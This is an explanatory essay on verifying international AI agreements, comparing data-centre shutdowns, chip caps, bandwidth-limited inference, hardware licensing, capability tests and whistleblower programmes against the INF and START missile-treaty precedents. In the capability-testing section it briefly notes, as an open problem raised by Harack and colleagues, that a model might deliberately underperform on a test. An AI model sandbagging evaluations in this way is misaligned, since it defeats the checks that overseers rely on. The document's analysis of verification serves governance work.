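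An auditor can check who received a model's answers more easily than why a researcher ran an experiment. A treaty could therefore require each company to declare how much compute it used to serve outside customers, and count everything else towards a limit. The limit would have to leave room for safety research. Companies could still try to evade the limit by having a customer generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, and that auditors with extensive access to each company check that it complies.

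## What can be verified without measuring training compute

Under a total ban on AI training, nobody would need to measure how much had taken place, because any training would be a violation. Arms control has precedents for total bans, and inspectors enforced some of them with much cruder tools than compute accounting.

### What missile inspectors counted

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Once each side had destroyed its stock, a single remaining missile was a violation, so inspectors didn't need an exact total. The missiles were also large. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned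 missile, but they couldn't enter the plants. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that new ways of checking missiles helped make the treaty possible.

The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two governments exchanged the locations of these weapons, agreed not to hide them from each other's satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Inspectors mostly counted missiles rather than warheads. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so a Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads.

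Both treaties relied on some measurement. START's warhead numbers worked like a table that converts chips into H100-equivalents. The INF ban depended on range, and a dispute over range helped end the treaty. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019.

AI chips are harder to ban than missiles because they have so many legitimate uses. Intermediate-range missiles had no civilian purpose, so the INF Treaty could prohibit owning them. The same AI chip can be used to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. A treaty that copied INF exactly would have to ban the chips. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to destroy existing chips and close the factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might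 need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that this wasn't clearly worth losing the chips' other uses.

The alternatives below leave at least some chips in existence.

| Agreement or method | What a verifier would examine | What a violation would look like | Main cost to the inspected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down listed data centres | Power supply, seals, cameras, heat | A running server, missing chips or an unlisted site | All legitimate use of the chips |
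| Capping the number of chips | Serial numbers, production and sales records | Chips above the cap or missing from the register | Growth beyond the cap |
| Allowing only approved inference | Network links, samples of the work | An extra cable or an unapproved model | New training |
| Licensing chips for fixed periods | Sealed enclosures, signed renewals | A broken enclosure or a chip that runs without a licence | Dependence on other governments' approval |
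| Limiting models by tested capability | Test results from a confirmed copy of the model | A model over the limit still in use, or hidden from testers | Testers' access and possible delays |
| Notifying incidents | Messages, and damage to its own networks | A serious incident that the other side concealed | Disclosure of failures |
| Using human sources | Reports, interviews, intelligence | Credible testimony about secret work | Possible leaks and closer contact with foreign officials |

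### Shutting down data centres

A closed data centre is much easier to check than a working one because there is no legitimate computation to subtract. For a working site with 100,000 H100s and a 5 per cent accounting error, the detection limit was 2.1 × 10^26 operations a year. At a closed site, inspectors only have to notice that a machine is on. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 11 kilowatts and performs about 10^23 operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If inspectors could reliably detect one such server running, the detection limit would be about 2,000 times lower.

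Inspectors could now verify that a data center is shut down. They would disconnect the power, look for hidden cables and backup generators, seal the racks and install cameras. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

Two proposals include shutdowns as a fallback. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, operators would have to switch off any AI hardware that the joint technical body couldn't monitor well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that it was off. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases a verifier could demand a pause while it investigated a suspected violation. During a pause, the verifier would know that no violation was continuing at declared sites, but not what had happened there before or what was happening elsewhere.

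A shutdown still needs a rule for which sites must close. It could use the draft treaty's cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents, but inspectors would have trouble finding clusters that small. Clusters above a cutoff of 1,000 H100s would be easier to find, but a site just below it could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. Both cutoffs are based on hardware capacity, which inspectors can calculate from a chip count and data sheets without knowing what the chips computed or how efficiently.

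Going without 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $1.75 billion at $2 per chip-hour, and customers would lose the services that ran on them.

### Capping the number of chips

A cap on chip ownership lets the parties keep using the chips they have. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier would only need a declaration of what each party owns and a way to search for undeclared clusters. Companies could keep their code and data private because the verifier wouldn't have to inspect what the chips are running. Such a cap is the closest AI equivalent of START. Inspectors could begin with serial numbers and site visits, although existing chip registers are far from complete.

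A cap on chips needs a performance rating for each type of chip, for the same reason START needed its warhead numbers. It also controls training only loosely. An owner with 10,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year and use them all to train one model. To keep an owner below 10^24 operations a year at the same utilisation, the cap would have to be about 80 chips. Chip caps are therefore suited to keeping two countries' computing capacity roughly equal, or to slowing its growth. They are a poor way to prohibit a particular size of model unless they are so low that they also rule out most commercial services.

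### Allowing only approved inference

An agreement could instead let companies run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing this by limiting the network connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to anything outside. The slow link could carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

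Suppose the outside link is limited to one megabyte per second, enough for 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. A full set of updates for Llama 3.1 405B is about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so sending it once would take more than nine days. Ordinary training would need about a million such exchanges. Developers can exchange updates less often and compress them, so negotiators would have to lower the limit as those methods improved.

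Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. But a slow outside link doesn't prevent training inside the group. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in a little over two days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months. Fine-tuning an existing model could take much less time. The agreement would therefore need to limit both bandwidth and the size of each group, and negotiators would have to calculate both limits from the amount of training they were willing to leave undetected.

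The verifier also has to confirm that the chips are running an approved model, which requires re-execution or another technical test of inference. Some approved models could still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing harmful work, such as research towards a more powerful successor. In August 2025 they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. The parties to an agreement that permits inference would need to revisit that judgement whenever they approved a newer model.

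### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip could also be built to work only if its owner regularly obtained permission. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip.

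The second processor would enforce rules written in its software and stop the chip if the owner didn't install an approved update about every three months. An agreed number of the parties would have to sign each update. The chip wouldn't need to report anything and could work in a building with no internet connection. Inspectors would mainly check that the enclosures were genuine and intact.

A licence that only switches a chip on or off does not cover what the owner does with the chip while the licence lasts. In three months, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest other rules that the same device could enforce, including a limit on the total operations in a training run or a licence for computations of a certain size. The treaty would then need a unit of compute, but the device would count the operations and could stop a run before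 it exceeded the limit.

The signatures create a political problem. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could disable the other's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, each could approve its own chips. Adding other countries would help only if both trusted them to hold the deciding votes. For owners who fear ever stricter rules, Petrie and colleagues propose letting any chip permanently return to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum number of chips in a cluster. This would protect owners, but a developer might then try to train one model across many small clusters. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such training will lose very little efficiency.

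In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected built-in chip controls to take several years to develop. They were confident that some version would work, but not that it could be secure enough without making the chips much more expensive to use. A prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, was under way, but it wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. By November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in controls that could withstand attacks by a state, and allowed another two to five years to develop them.

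### Limits based on what a model can do

A limit on tested capability is the most direct rule if the concern is what a model can do. A treaty might forbid the release of any model that gave substantial help with biological weapons, however much compute its training took. The simplest agreement would only require parties to run the test. Baker and colleagues note that when a rule requires a party to carry out some piece of work, the verifier only has to confirm that the work took place and doesn't need an account of all the party's other computing.

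A verifier that tests a model has to know that it is the same model the company uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to confirm this. In 2024 they expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. They also considered the tests immature. Harack and colleagues list as an open problem that a model might deliberately perform badly on a test.

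Testing a model still requires the parties to agree on quantities, including a passing score and how much computation the model may use to reach it, since extra computation can raise the score. They also have to decide when to test. Baker and colleagues suggest testing each time training compute or performance on a standard benchmark has risen by a set amount. Using training compute as the trigger requires counting operations, while using benchmark performance avoids this but relies on the developer to run the benchmark honestly.

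No test can cover a model that the developer hides, and a test that finds a dangerous model comes too late to prevent its creation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore uses tests to supplement its limits on compute. Its joint technical body could pause an approved training run if the model began to show worrying abilities, and could use test results to adjust those limits.

### Notifying incidents

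Notification burdens the parties much less than a limit does, and they can begin as soon as they agree on what to report. It works best for events that the other side can observe for itself. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, which both could detect with radar and satellites. A break-in by an AI agent may be just as visible to its victim, but the other side probably won't see an accident inside a laboratory.

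Harack and colleagues rate agreements to share knowledge of AI risks as verifiable today, provided the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. They don't think states could yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems, and say only "maybe" to whether states could do so after five years of serious effort.

The parties can define a serious incident by the damage, the cost or the number of computers affected, but they need a measure of compute if they want warnings before anything has gone wrong. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to their treaty in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs above an agreed threshold and each year exchange confidential lists of data-centre locations and capacities.

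### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff.

If each of the 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Real employees' decisions aren't independent, and a government could choose loyal employees, watch them closely and tell most of them very little. AI may also reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs, though someone would still have to run the data centre.

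Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme that would work even if the state monitored its citizens' phones and computers. The company would regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the verifier controlled. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody outside could tell who had reported something. Employees could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about their own work, and say whether they were true. The verifier would see only a digital fingerprint of the declarations, which would let it confirm that the company had made the same claims elsewhere. Rewards could encourage reports, but the verifier should pay them only after confirming an allegation, to discourage false reports.

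Interviewers can ask people similar questions and look for contradictions between their answers, in case some are lying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let officials track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's cooperation, but they may not be able to share their evidence without exposing their sources.

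All three methods are ready to use, but their reliability is uncertain and depends partly on how the treaty defines a violation. Under a complete ban, a technician who sees a model in training knows that it is a violation. If the limit is 10^24 operations, the same technician may not know whether the run will use 9 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24. An employee can report a secret building or a false logbook without calculating anything, but often can't tell whether an openly declared run exceeds the limit.

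A whistleblower's report also has to lead to an inspection. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it. An AI treaty would do better to copy some form of that rule, since human sources are of limited use if the accused government can block the investigation.

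### How much the parties want to keep using

Crude counts and human sources may be enough to verify a strict agreement. If every large data centre has to close, inspectors can use power readings and seals, and ordinary employees can recognise a violation. The main remaining uncertainty is hidden chips, which a more precise measure of training wouldn't help to find. The verifier would do better to spend its money on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

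But those methods can't confirm compliance with an agreement that lets companies serve customers and train models below a limit. Even a compliant company would have running chips, a hot building and staff training models. A verifier would have to know how much of the computing went into each model, which isn't necessary for verifying a shutdown. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

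The choice between a strict agreement and a permissive one depends mainly on how much legitimate use governments would give up. Even a strict agreement becomes partly permissive if it exempts some sites, and military and intelligence agencies would probably ask for exemptions. Scher and colleagues would let the joint body in their proposed treaty use different methods at sensitive facilities, with less access for foreign inspectors. Under a shutdown, a large exempt site would be the obvious place to train a forbidden model, so the verifier would need finer measurements there even if every commercial data centre had closed.

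The draft treaty's rule on unmonitored hardware could combine the two approaches. Chips would stay off until the joint technical body could reliably monitor them, and an operator who wanted to use them again would have to accept the meters, inspections or re-execution checks this required. Companies would then have a commercial reason to help develop those methods, because they couldn't earn money from the chips until the methods worked.
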